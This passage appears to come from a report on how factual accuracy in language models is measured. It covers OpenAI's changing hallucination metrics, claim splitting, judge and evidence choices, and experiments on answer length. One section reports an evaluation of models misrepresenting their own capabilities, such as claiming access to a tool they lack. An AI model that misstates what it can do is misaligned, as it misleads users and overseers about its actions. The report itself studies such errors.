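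The second measure is also the most exposed to selection. If GPT-5.5 or a close relative made the original error, GPT-5.5 is likely to repeat it. A newer model has no such connection to the error and will usually avoid it, even if it makes just as many others.

Using the same two measures, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on the flagged conversations and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. The gains were largest when the models answered quickly, with little reasoning. This matters because OpenAI wrote in August that the vast majority of use takes place at the lowest reasoning settings. GPT-5.2's results came from the highest setting.

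Neither measure counts claims, so the comparisons between flagship models from GPT-5.6 Sol onwards do not show whether a lower response-level error rate came from more accurate claims or from fewer claims. Sol's answers were 15% to 24% shorter than GPT-5.5's in all four of OpenAI's health tests, so part of Sol's slight improvement could be due to length. Astra's health answers were about as long as Sol's, so length is a less likely explanation for the larger improvement in September.

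### The 4.2% hallucination rate

News reports about GPT-6 Astra often cite a different figure, a fall in the hallucination rate reported by OpenAI from 12.2% to 4.2%, which probably has little to do with long factual answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the result under alignment, as an "internal hallucination benchmark". In the same announcement, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of misleading claims by the model about its own capabilities, and says Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent what it can do. Since 12.2% is 2.9 times 4.2%, the two descriptions almost certainly refer to the same test. A typical error would be claiming access to a tool the model doesn't have.

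The figure also changed after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the announcement from launch day. The first copies gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. A later copy gave 2% and 9.4%, but the original numbers were back by the next day. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers interviewed by Forlini, pointed out that OpenAI's technical report gives barely any details about the test and omits the number of test items.

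OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That uncertainty is minor on a test where models score 50%, but it can be as large as the improvement when error rates are below 10%. For example, the gain from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 with search was 2.7 points, and Astra's figure halved and then doubled again with no change of model.

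OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional work, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, but no separate section on factual accuracy.

### Short-answer tests from other developers

Developers also report factual accuracy on short questions, which are much easier to grade. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, covers three such tests in English. On a set called 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of questions correctly and expressed uncertainty on 12.9%, so it presumably got the other 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly. Mythos Preview also led Anthropic's models on SimpleQA Verified, with 70.2% correct, and on AA-Omniscience, with 70.8%.

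These short-answer results show that the newer model knows more, but they can't replace a long-form test. OpenAI's GPT-5 results include both kinds of test for the same models. On SimpleQA, o3 answered 54% of questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 44%, yet o3 apparently made more than four times as many errors per claim in biographies. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of wrong SimpleQA answers fell only from 46% to 40%, while the error rate in biographies fell from 24.2% to 3.7%.

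In a biography, unlike in a short-answer test, the model chooses which facts to include. It can leave out an uncertain birthplace and write about a well-known career instead, so its error rate can fall substantially without much new knowledge.

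## Whether scores from different years can be compared

In 2023, human annotators found support for 58.3% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. Two years later, using prompts from the same benchmark, OpenAI apparently found errors in only 5.6% of GPT-4o's claims. If these figures are comparable, the error rate fell from 42% to 6%.

WildHallucinations used the same checker for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, and GPT-4o, and found a much smaller gap. On prompts about people, the checker rejected 20% of GPT-3.5's claims and 12% of GPT-4o's. The biography study covered different subjects, which could also make the results differ, but a change in how researchers scored the answers probably explains part of the sevenfold fall, and possibly most of it.

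### How finely the checker splits

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) scored text using several methods of splitting it into claims and found that FActScore depends on the method. Small changes to the instructions had little effect. With fewer worked examples, the splitting model produced 1.3 more claims on average, and FActScore changed by only 0.06%.

A better splitting method can produce a lower FActScore. The paper also rates each method by its DecompScore, which is higher when the method produces more small claims that the original text supports. One method had a far higher DecompScore than the others but a lower FActScore than most of them. A laboratory that switched to this method could therefore see its model's measured factual precision fall even though the model had not changed. The paper treats the score from the best splitting method as the most reliable estimate, and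 recommends discarding any claim that the original text doesn't support.

A simple model shows why splitting matters so much for accurate texts. Suppose each detail is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and a claim with *k* details fails if any of them is wrong. The claim-level error rate is then

1 − (1 − e)^k

Suppose a claim counts as wrong if any of its details is wrong, and errors are independent. If 20% of details are wrong, claims with three details have an error rate of 49%, about 2.4 times the rate for single details. If 2% are wrong, the rate is 5.9%, almost three times as high. Precision drops by only 4 points in the second case, but developers usually report relative changes in the error rate, which make the difference look much larger. In real texts the effect is smaller because errors tend to occur together.

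### Dropped claims, unsettled claims and refusals

Annotators checked 320 claims for VeriScore and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Counting the inconclusive claims as errors raises the error rate from about 3% to 45% of the 320 claims.

| Treatment of inconclusive claims | Claim-level error rate |
|---|---|
| Count each as an error | 45.0% |
| Count each as half an error | 23.9% |
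| Leave them out of the total | 4.9% |
| Count them as correct | 2.8% |

VeriScore uses the first rule, and FactBench used half weights when selecting its prompts. A checker that reads full web pages would settle more of the claims, so the range would be narrower. OpenAI's o3 grader browses the web, but nobody can convert its error rates into VeriScore's terms without knowing how OpenAI counts "unsure" verdicts.

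Filtering claims can raise or lower the score. Removing irrelevant claims lowered VeriScore's precision in tests by Amatya and colleagues. It would have raised PerplexityAI's precision in the 2023 human annotation, because that annotation never counted irrelevant claims as supported.

Counting refusals as zero lowered ChatGPT's 2023 score from 58.3% to 50.0%. To avoid choosing a penalty for refusals, researchers can compare two models on the prompts that both answered and publish each model's abstention rate. But adding a third model usually shrinks the set of shared prompts, so scores from a two-model comparison can't be reused in a three-model one.

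Papers can also differ in how they average scores. Min and colleagues average the scores of individual answers, whereas Lage and Ostermann describe a model's FActScore as its supported claims divided by all its claims. Taken literally, the second method pools the claims from every answer, which gives long answers more weight.

### The judge model

Scores from Lage and Ostermann's open-model version of the estimator correlated almost perfectly with the original ones. But correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can be high even if the scores are far apart. In the 2023 comparison of twelve models, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.99, yet the ChatGPT judge scored StableLM only 1 point higher than the LLaMA judge did, and GPT-4 13 points higher.

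Changing the judge between two measurements can therefore distort a trend badly. The table uses the published scores for InstructGPT and GPT-4.

| Judge for InstructGPT | Judge for GPT-4 | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 20.3 points |
| LLaMA | LLaMA | 18.2 points |
| ChatGPT | LLaMA | 7.1 points |
| LLaMA | ChatGPT | 31.4 points |

With either judge used throughout, the gain is about 20 points. A researcher who changed judges would find a gain of 7 or 31.

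A conversion formula would not make scores from different judges fully comparable. InstructGPT and Vicuna 13B were 1 point apart with the LLaMA judge and 6 points apart with the ChatGPT judge, so two models with nearly the same score from one judge can need quite different corrections to match the other.

### The knowledge source

*MedScore* (2025) separates the effect of how medical answers are split into claims from the effect of the evidence used to check them. VeriScore normally searches Google and the FActScore estimator doesn't, so the paper first compares the splitting methods using the same verification for all of them. It then varies the verification and finds that this choice greatly changes the score.

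Checking claims against a fixed source favours older models, while checking them against a live one favours newer models. The FActScore estimator's copy of Wikipedia dates from April 2023, so it can't support claims about anything later. If 8% of a new model's claims concern later events, its precision can't exceed 92%, however accurate it is. An older model makes no such claims, so its score isn't lowered in this way.

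Checking facts with live search can put older answers at a disadvantage. An answer from 2023 that correctly named a country's prime minister may look false to a checker searching in 2026, so researchers who re-score old answers have to give the checker the date of each answer.

Scores also depend on whether the tested model had web access. When o3 wrote biographies from memory, 24.2% of its claims contained errors. With web access the figure was 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. For gpt-5-thinking, the rates were 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. Comparing o3 without web access to gpt-5-thinking with it would make the error rate appear to fall 24-fold, but the drop is about sixfold when both models have access or both lack it.

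### One name for several tests

"FActScore" can mean a formula, a program or a list of people to write about. "LongFact" is strictly a set of prompts. Wei and colleagues published it with the SAFE checker, but later papers often use the prompts with a different checker.

*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) uses the FActScore and LongFact prompts to measure a model's consistency with itself. The tested model splits its own answer into claims and writes up to three short questions about each one. It then answers the questions without seeing the original text and estimates how far the new answers contradict the old claims. GPT-4o scored 0.927 on the FActScore prompts and 0.974 on LongFact, where 1 means no contradictions. A model that gave the same false birth date every time would lose no points, so these scores do not measure factual precision.

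Liu and Wu (2024) also used biographies in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, and counted a claim as correct if Wikipedia supported it. They aimed to test confidence scores for individual claims, not to rank models.

| Test | Prompts | Evidence | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore estimator, 2023 | 500 people | Wikipedia copy | supported share of claims |
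| OpenAI, 2025 | FActScore and LongFact | live web browsing | share of claims with errors |
| *MAD-Fact* | 250 from LongFact | debate between models, with optional search | weighted share of supported claims |
| *Beyond Precision* | 183 people, 200 from LongFact | documents retrieved for each question | supported share of claims |
| Fan, Duan and Xu | FActScore and LongFact | the model's own short answers | consistency |

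### GPT-5 Thinking in two reports

OpenAI tested the same model on real ChatGPT prompts in August and December 2025. The December rates appear only in charts, and the values here come from secondary accounts.

| Report | Browsing | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | on | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| December 2025, according to Aigazine | on | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| December 2025, according to Mashable | probably off | – | probably 16.8% |

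The text of the December report supports the low claim-level rate. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as at most slightly better than GPT-5 Thinking. But GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was under 1% in five fields, which would have been a large improvement if GPT-5 Thinking had still been at 4.5%. This suggests that the scale had changed, though it doesn't confirm the exact figure of 1.1%, because the five fields cover only some of the prompts.

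OpenAI's description does not reveal the change. Both reports mention prompts representative of real conversations and a grading model with web access. Yet between the two reports, the share of faulty claims fell by three quarters while the share of answers with a major error rose by half. A uniformly stricter or more lenient grader would have moved both rates in the same direction.

One possible explanation is that the December grader counted many more claims per answer. In August, 100 answers contained about 34 false claims, and 4.8 of those answers had a major error. At the same ratio, 7.3 answers with a major error in December would correspond to about 52 false claims. With an error rate of 1.1%, 100 answers would then contain about 4,700 claims, or 47 each, compared with 7.5 in August. Finer splitting, longer answers or prompts that call for more facts could all have contributed. Alternatively,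 the grader may have classed a larger share of errors as major, in which case as few as 7 claims per answer would fit the figures.

The model may have changed as well, because OpenAI takes its comparison values from the latest versions of earlier models.

*GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post, quotes Mashable's figures as average hallucination rates: 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2, 12.7% is the share of GPT-5.1's answers with errors when search is off, so the other two figures are almost certainly shares of answers with errors too. Comparing the 16.8% with August's 4.5% would wrongly suggest that GPT-5 Thinking had become almost four times less reliable.

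Even figures published on the same day differ slightly. For GPT-5.2 with search, the share of answers with errors is 5.8% in Aigazine, 6.1% in the announcement and 6.2% in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. Without search, it is 12.0% in the announcement and 10.9% in Mashable. The gain over GPT-5.1 without search is therefore 6% or 14%, depending on the source.

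### Breaks in OpenAI's series

OpenAI changed both its prompts and its measures as it released new flagship models.

| Model | Prompts | Claim-level result | Response-level result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | typical ChatGPT conversations | rate | rate, major errors |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | – | none at launch | none at launch |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | typical ChatGPT conversations | rate, in a chart | rate, major errors |
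| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | conversations with flagged errors | percentage reduction | percentage reduction, any error |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | conversations with flagged errors | none | any error; repeat of the flagged error |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | conversations with flagged errors | none | any error; repeat of the flagged error |

The change of prompts in March 2026 is the most serious break. Error rates on flagged conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, so the 2026 rates aren't comparable with the 2025 rates. The response-level measure also became stricter. It used to count only major errors but now counts any error, so an answer with one minor error now fails. Claim-level results for flagship models stop after GPT-5.5.

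OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing its safety scores with those in earlier reports, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. The warning is in the section on harmful requests, but the same reasons apply to scores for factual errors.

### Why successive reductions do not multiply

It is tempting to bridge the breaks by multiplying OpenAI's percentage reductions. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, the claim-level error rate fell by 65%. Aigazine's values imply a further 27% from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI reports 33% for GPT-5.4 and 23% for GPT-5.5. Starting from o3's rate of 12.7%, this gives

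12.7% × 0.35 × 0.73 × 0.67 × 0.77 ≈ 1.7%

for GPT-5.5. But the December test already put GPT-5.2 at 0.8%. Applying only the last two reductions to that figure gives 0.4%. The same published results thus lead to two estimates that differ by a factor of four, and neither is reliable.

A percentage reduction in errors applies only to the prompts that produced it. Suppose 90% of claims in ordinary use are easy and 10% are difficult, and three successive models improve only on the difficult ones.

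| Model | Error rate, easy claims | Error rate, difficult claims | Error rate, all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| B | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| C | 1% | 5% | 1.4% |

A developer who tests only difficult prompts finds that the error rate halves twice, a total reduction of 75%. In ordinary use, the error rate falls by 52%.

The effect of selection can also compound across model generations. If a developer builds a test from one model's mistakes, an equally good successor can appear to make 44% fewer errors, as in the earlier example with 1,000 questions. If the developer then builds a new test from the successor's mistakes and tries a third equally good model on it, the two apparent reductions combine to 69%, with no real improvement. The effect of selection in OpenAI's tests is probably much smaller.

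Updates to older models can bias the total in the other direction. Suppose a model launches with an error rate of 10%, an update lowers it to 8%, and its successor reaches 6%. The developer compares the successor with the updated version and reports a 25% reduction, although the rate has fallen by 40% since launch. The 20% reduction from the update isn't counted in either release. One name can also refer to two models at the same time. OpenAI notes in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the GPT-5.6 Sol in its comparison is slightly different from the version in ChatGPT's chat product.

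Multiplying the changes from each model to the next works when every model has answered the same prompts and one checker has scored all the answers. In that case, the first and last models' scores are on the same scale and can be compared directly, without the intermediate steps.

### What a valid comparison needs

The most reliable method is to run the old and new models together, with the same prompts, web access, reasoning effort and instructions. Sharing prompts also makes the comparison more precise. With 500 prompts and a standard deviation of 20 points between answers, the margin of error for the difference is about 2.5 points if each model gets its own prompts, and about 1.8 points if both get the same prompts and their scores correlate at 0.5.

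Scores need to be published with the settings used to produce them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement gives each model's highest score at any reasoning effort, and most users never select the effort level that produced it. In September 2026, OpenAI also revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health answers, 19 days after release because the original run had been misconfigured. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should state what changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

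Developers eventually withdraw old models, so researchers should store complete answers, including refusals, with the date and exact model version. They can then re-score the answers when a better checker appears. Re-scoring is cheap compared with human annotation. At the FActScore estimator's price of $1 per 100 sentences, re-scoring all 6,500 biographies from the 2023 comparison would cost roughly $500. Stored claims and verdicts are useful for finding mistakes, but they can't replace the full text, because a new checker may split it into different claims.

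The evidence also needs a date. A frozen collection of documents gives every model the same evidence, provided the prompts avoid events after the collection's date. If the subject requires live search, the checker can save the pages it used as a starting point for later checks. Those pages may not cover everything a newer model writes, so new claims still need new searches, which are best run for all the models at the same time.

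The checker should also stay the same, which is easier with an open judge model. But it will eventually need to be replaced, because its false alarms will hide the differences between very accurate models.

Replacing the checker requires having the old and new checkers score the same stored answers. These answers should come from several models, including the newest, because the gap between two checkers' scores can range from 1 to 13 points depending on which model wrote the answers. People also need to label a sample of each checker's verdicts, since comparing the scores shows that the checkers disagree but not which one is right.

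Liu and Wu found that confidence scores that were accurate across all biographies became unreliable for particular groups of people. Similarly, a conversion between two checkers' scores could be accurate on average but work only for famous subjects and not for obscure ones. Researchers should therefore compare the checkers separately for each kind of subject. Where they still have the text of the old answers, they should re-score it instead of converting the old scores.

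After updating some of its alignment tests in September 2026, OpenAI kept Astra's original results in the main report and added results from the updated tests in an appendix. To do the same for factual errors, OpenAI would have had to run GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on both typical and flagged conversations in March 2026 and publish claim-level and response-level error rates for each.

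## Experiments on answer length

In the biographies that Min and colleagues had annotated by hand, factual precision was significantly lower for claims near the end than for claims near the beginning. This was true of all three systems, even PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. Min and colleagues suggest two reasons. Biographies tend to open with basics such as nationality and profession, which appear more often in a model's training text than the details that follow. A model also builds each sentence on the ones before it, so an early mistake can lead to later ones.

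Rare details and accumulated mistakes both come late in the text, so annotated answers alone can't separate these explanations. Separating them requires an experiment that controls how much the model writes or what it has already written.

### Longer answers from the same model

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* reports experiments on answer length with GPT-4o. The model wrote about the 183 people from the annotated FActScore study and about 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. The prompts differed only in the requested length, which ranged from about 100 to 500 words. The checker, BAFE, looked for each claim in Wikipedia first and searched Google only for claims that Wikipedia didn't support.

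| Requested length | Biographies | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 94.5% | 98.1% |
| 200 words | 92.2% | – |
| 500 words | 90.5% | 96.9% |

Factual precision fell gradually on both sets, by 4 points for people and 1.2 points for other subjects. The drop is larger for the added text alone, because these averages also include the accurate opening of each long answer.

### The precision of the added claims

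Marginal precision is the share of the added claims that the evidence supports. Suppose an answer grows from 20 claims to 30 and its overall precision falls from 95% to 90%. The short version has 19 correct claims and the long one has 27, so 8 of the 10 new claims are correct:

(30 × 0.90 − 20 × 0.95) ÷ (30 − 20) = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

Lengthening the answer from 20 claims to 30 adds eight correct facts and two false ones. The overall error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, but the added claims have an error rate of 20%, four times that of the first 20.

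The same calculation works for GPT-4o's answers if the number of claims grows in proportion to the words and the start of a long answer is as accurate as a short answer. In biographies, the error rate is then 5.5% in the first 100 words and about 10.5% in the next 400. For the other subjects, it rises from 1.9% to about 3.4%. The error rate nearly doubles in both cases, but overall precision drops much more for biographies.

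Most of the decline in precision in GPT-4o's biographies happens early, and precision is then fairly steady, at least up to 500 words. By the same method, it is about 89.9% in the second hundred words and 89.4% in the 300 words after that. Precision by sentence follows a similar pattern, at 97.1% for the first sentence, 92.0% for the second, and 90.8% for everything after the first.

### Three possible causes

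The experiments, all on biographies, test three explanations: early errors cause later ones, a long preceding text makes the model less accurate, or the model runs out of facts it has learned well.

To test whether errors lead to more errors, the researchers first measured whether unsupported claims cluster. The correlation between neighbouring claims was about 0.1, and between claims further apart it was close to zero. If 9% of claims are unsupported, a correlation of 0.1 means that the chance of an error is about 18% after an unsupported claim and 8% after a supported one. But even if earlier errors caused all of this clustering, they would account for only about a tenth of all errors. Some of the clustering probably arises because the checker splits one wrong sentence into several wrong claims.

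The researchers then put factual errors in the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o write the rest. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| Part of the biography | Original first sentence | Altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.8% | 91.2% |

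The planted errors barely affected the text that followed. However, a wrong birth date is a mild test because little else in a biography depends on it, and a wrong profession could affect the later text more.

To test whether the length of the preceding text affects precision, the researchers asked for a section on a person's early life or personal life, followed by 200 words on that person's career. They varied the first section from 100 to 500 words and scored only the second. The second section's precision stayed between 92.3% and 92.8%.

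The third test kept answers at about 400 words and varied the number of topics. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher with two topics for every pair tested. For early life and career, it was 88.3% with two topics and 86.0% with one. If the first 200 words on a topic are equally accurate in both versions, the second 200 words have a precision of about 84%.

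The results favour exhaustion, the first of the two reasons that Min and colleagues gave. GPT-4o lost precision when it had to write more about the same topic, but hardly any when it had simply written more or started with an error. Exhaustion may not fully explain the loss, though. In 100 words about the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became chief justice in Andhra Pradesh in February 2010. In 200 words, it wrongly put his appointment in 2009. If the date in the short answer is right, the model had the correct information and still got it wrong in the longer text.

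### Where running out of facts can't be the cause

A model writing a biography chooses which facts to include. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) specified the facts instead. They gave 16 small open models (1 to 12 billion parameters) 600 prompts that each asked for five specific facts, and also asked for each fact separately.

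Accuracy in the combined answers fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth. Part of the fall may come from the questions, because a language model wrote them from Wikipedia articles and may have put the basics first. But almost all the models were also more accurate when they answered the same questions one at a time. For roughly a quarter of the facts, a model was right in one format and wrong in the other. The separate answer was usually the right one, so these models got facts wrong in combined answers that they could state correctly when asked separately.

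Correct and incorrect claims also came in streaks. After four correct claims in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, compared with 24% after three incorrect ones. This could be due to error propagation, or just to some subjects being easier than others, since half of the prompts concerned very popular Wikipedia pages and half very obscure ones.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found stronger evidence that errors can spread. They tested more than 50 models on tasks whose answers a program can compute. In one task, the model replaces every letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A pairs with T, and C with G). They altered letters the model had already written and had it write the next one again. Errors in the earlier output made the next letter more likely to be wrong, and adding errors lowered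 accuracy more than correcting them raised it. Length separately reduced accuracy, but 95% of that loss came within about the first 67 items.

The DNA task requires no recalled facts, so the result doesn't contradict the one for biographies. Wrong letters may act as examples of a wrong rule, which the model then follows, whereas a wrong birth date gives the model no pattern to follow when it lists films.

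Summaries are a third case. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that in long summaries, of 800 words for example, content that the source document doesn't support is concentrated near the end. The model has the whole document available, so it can't run out of facts as it does when writing from memory, although it may run out of main points. The explanation for GPT-4o's biographies therefore may not apply to every kind of long text.

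### Newer models

Since the controlled experiment covers only GPT-4o, it can't show whether newer models lose less precision as they write more. In percentage points, they probably do, because they make fewer errors. If a model gets 1% of claims wrong in the first 100 words and 1.9% in the next 400, its overall precision falls only from 99% to 98.3%. The curve would look much flatter than GPT-4o's for biographies, but the added text would still be almost twice as error-prone as the opening. A fair comparison between generations therefore needs the ratio of the two error rates as well as the slope.

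OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer than GPT-5.4 and gets a smaller share of them wrong. A newer model can therefore write more without losing precision, but the comparison doesn't show how either model's precision changes over the course of an answer.

Models also differ in how closely their error counts follow length. *Lost in Stories* (2026) counts contradictions in long generated stories rather than false claims about the world. The correlation between length and the number of errors was 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The count rose roughly in a straight line, as it would if the error rate per word were constant, so a higher count in longer texts does not prove that the later parts are worse.

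### Comparing answers of different lengths

The simplest way to control for length is to ask every model for the same number of words, but models follow such instructions unevenly. In *RECOM* (2026), a test with questions from Reddit, average answer length ranged from 11.9 to 32.8 words across models told to stay under 50. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, set a limit of 3,000 words. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded it at medium reasoning effort, while Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded it in all 30 of its texts, averaging 5,239 words.

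The benchmark cut overlong texts to the length limit before grading. In a test of factual precision, this would remove the part where errors are most common and so favour a model that exceeded the limit. A limit can also change what a model writes. GPT-6 Astra's texts averaged 7,084 words without a limit, three times as many as with one, so a score at a fixed length may be a poor measure of the answers users normally get.

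A precision curve lets researchers compare models without instructing them on length. The checker scores the first 10 claims of each answer, then the first 20, then the first 30, and researchers compare models at the same count. Suppose one model makes 20 claims and another makes 30, and 95% of the first 20 are correct for both. If the second model's overall score is lower, the difference comes entirely from its last 10 claims. Every point on the curve must use the same set of answers. Otherwise, the higher counts include only long answers, which are more likely to be about well-known subjects, and precision may appear to recover.

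A minimum count deals with the opposite problem, answers that say almost nothing. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a method called FAITH, which made its answers extremely short. The trained model's biographies averaged 0.6 claims, down from 27.6. Its precision of 37.4% was the highest of the six versions tested, but it ranked last on F1@K, which also rewards a sufficient number of correct claims.

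The choice of the minimum, K, is partly arbitrary, and in the same tests changing K shifted the F1@K of identical answers by more than 0.1. Scoring also requires a rule for answers that make no claims. On general factual requests, the FAITH model's precision was 10% when these answers counted as zero and 78% when they were excluded.

A gentler alternative is to add 1 to the total number of claims, as the reward in FactGRPO does. An answer with 9 correct claims out of 10 then scores 0.82, and one with 27 out of 30 scores 0.87. The penalty shrinks as answers get longer.

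Regression can be used to estimate how much the score usually changes with length and adjust every score to a common length. The estimate should come from the same model writing at different lengths. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate (rank correlation of about 0.7), apparently because the more capable models wrote more. GPT-5.5 came second with about 990 words per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. A regression across models would attribute part of the difference in ability to length.

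*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares concise, neutral and detailed answers to 50 questions, scored by how faithful they are to a supplied text. Concise answers looked more faithful before adjustment for length, but after it they scored 0.71 and detailed answers scored 0.82. This reversal is weak evidence for detailed answers, because the prompts determined the length and a regression can't cleanly separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of length.

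### OpenAI's adjustment for health answers

HealthBench gives points for meeting criteria written by physicians. A longer answer has more chances to meet them, so length tends to raise this score, whereas it tends to lower factual precision. OpenAI ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity to estimate the effect. It now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers:

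adjusted score = score − 2.99 × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

For GPT-5.1, with 64.2 points and an average of 4,222 characters, the deduction is 13.3 points, which leaves 50.9.

| Model | Score before adjustment | Average characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

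The adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last and GPT-6 Astra from last to first. According to OpenAI, the prompts don't tell the models about the penalty.

The length adjustment can lower the scores of other developers' models even more. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the steeper rate for HealthBench Hard, 3.92 points per 500 characters, to a medical model whose answers average about 4,100 characters. After adjustment, KMed-31B scores 25.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers average about 1,700 characters, scores 41.2. Reversing the formula gives roughly 42 and 39, so KMed-31B was slightly ahead before the adjustment.

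A deduction for length can penalize useful detail. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report that answers under 2,000 characters from a medical system built by their company, TietAI, scored worst on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians. They then shortened the system's answers from an average of 4,383 characters to 2,789, with instructions to cut verbosity and keep the content. The score rose by 1.1 points with GPT-5.4 as the grader and fell by 1.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

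At OpenAI's rate for this test, the shorter answers should have reduced deductions by about 4.7 points. If GPT-5.4's score includes the full deduction, the shorter answers scored about 3.6 points lower on content. Differences this small are uncertain with 525 questions, but they suggest that the cuts removed material that earned points.

The length adjustment removes only the average gain from writing more, so particularly useful detail still raises the score. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5's answers were about 500 characters longer than GPT-5.4's. They scored 5.3 points higher before the adjustment and 3.7 points higher after it.

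This answers only part of the objection, because the average gain includes useful content as well as padding. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this point about its own adjustment. Its researchers asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers and found a gain of about 2.9 points per 500 characters, close to OpenAI's figure despite different criteria. To check their ranking of ten models, they adjusted the scores using this gain. The ranking stayed the same for cases from real patient records and changed slightly for simplified ones. OpenAI publishes the original score and average length next to each adjusted score, so readers can also judge the ranking without the adjustment.

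For factual precision, the same method would add points to long answers. GPT-4o's biographies lost an average of one point per 100 words, so a 500-word biography would gain 4 points relative to a 100-word one, even if the extra words were filler. A precision curve avoids this bonus. It also avoids assuming a straight line, which fits the data poorly because more than half of the loss came between 100 and 200 words.

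## Whether models gain correct facts or only shed false ones

Factual precision rises when answers contain more correct claims, fewer false ones, or both. If a model's answers average 24 correct claims and 16 false ones, four different changes would raise its precision from 60% to 80%.

| Change | Correct claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 24 | 16 | 60% |
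| The model only adds correct facts | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| It replaces false claims with correct ones | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| It leaves out false claims only | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| It leaves out claims of both kinds | 12 | 3 | 80% |

Published counts make it possible to split a gain into its two parts. The ratio of correct to false claims grows from 1.5 to 4 in every case. When the model replaces claims, that growth is the product of a rise in correct claims (32 ÷ 24 = 1.33) and a fall in false ones (16 ÷ 8 = 2). If *S* is the number of correct claims and *N* the number of false ones, before (0) and after (1), the share of the gain that comes from correct claims is

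ln(S₁ ÷ S₀) ÷ [ln(S₁ ÷ S₀) + ln(N₀ ÷ N₁)]

The share is 29% when the model replaces claims, 100% when it only adds facts, and negative when it loses correct claims as well as false ones. In the experiments below, "false" means the checker found no support for the claim.

### Training on the model's own answers

Post-training a raw model usually takes two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

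Training a model on more accurate examples can add false claims while adding almost no correct ones. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 7B retrieved documents, which raised the precision of its biographies from 39% to 55%, and then trained the model to imitate those biographies without retrieval. On a separate set of people, it made 13.5 correct claims and 23.7 false ones per biography, compared with 13.4 and 21.8 for a model trained on its own, less accurate biographies. Preference training that favoured the retrieval-based biographies was worse, with 12.7 correct claims and 34.9 false ones. The model had apparently learned to include unfamiliar details without having the knowledge to get them right.

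Lin and colleagues therefore developed FLAME, which uses the model's own answers to factual prompts as training examples. Its preference training ranks the model's answers by the share of supported claims, and uses separate pairs of answers to reward following instructions. The table shows results for biographies by Llama-2 70B. The win rate is the share of general instructions for which a judge model preferred a version's answer over that of the model with ordinary preference training.

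| Version of Llama-2 70B | Precision | Correct claims | False claims | Win rate |
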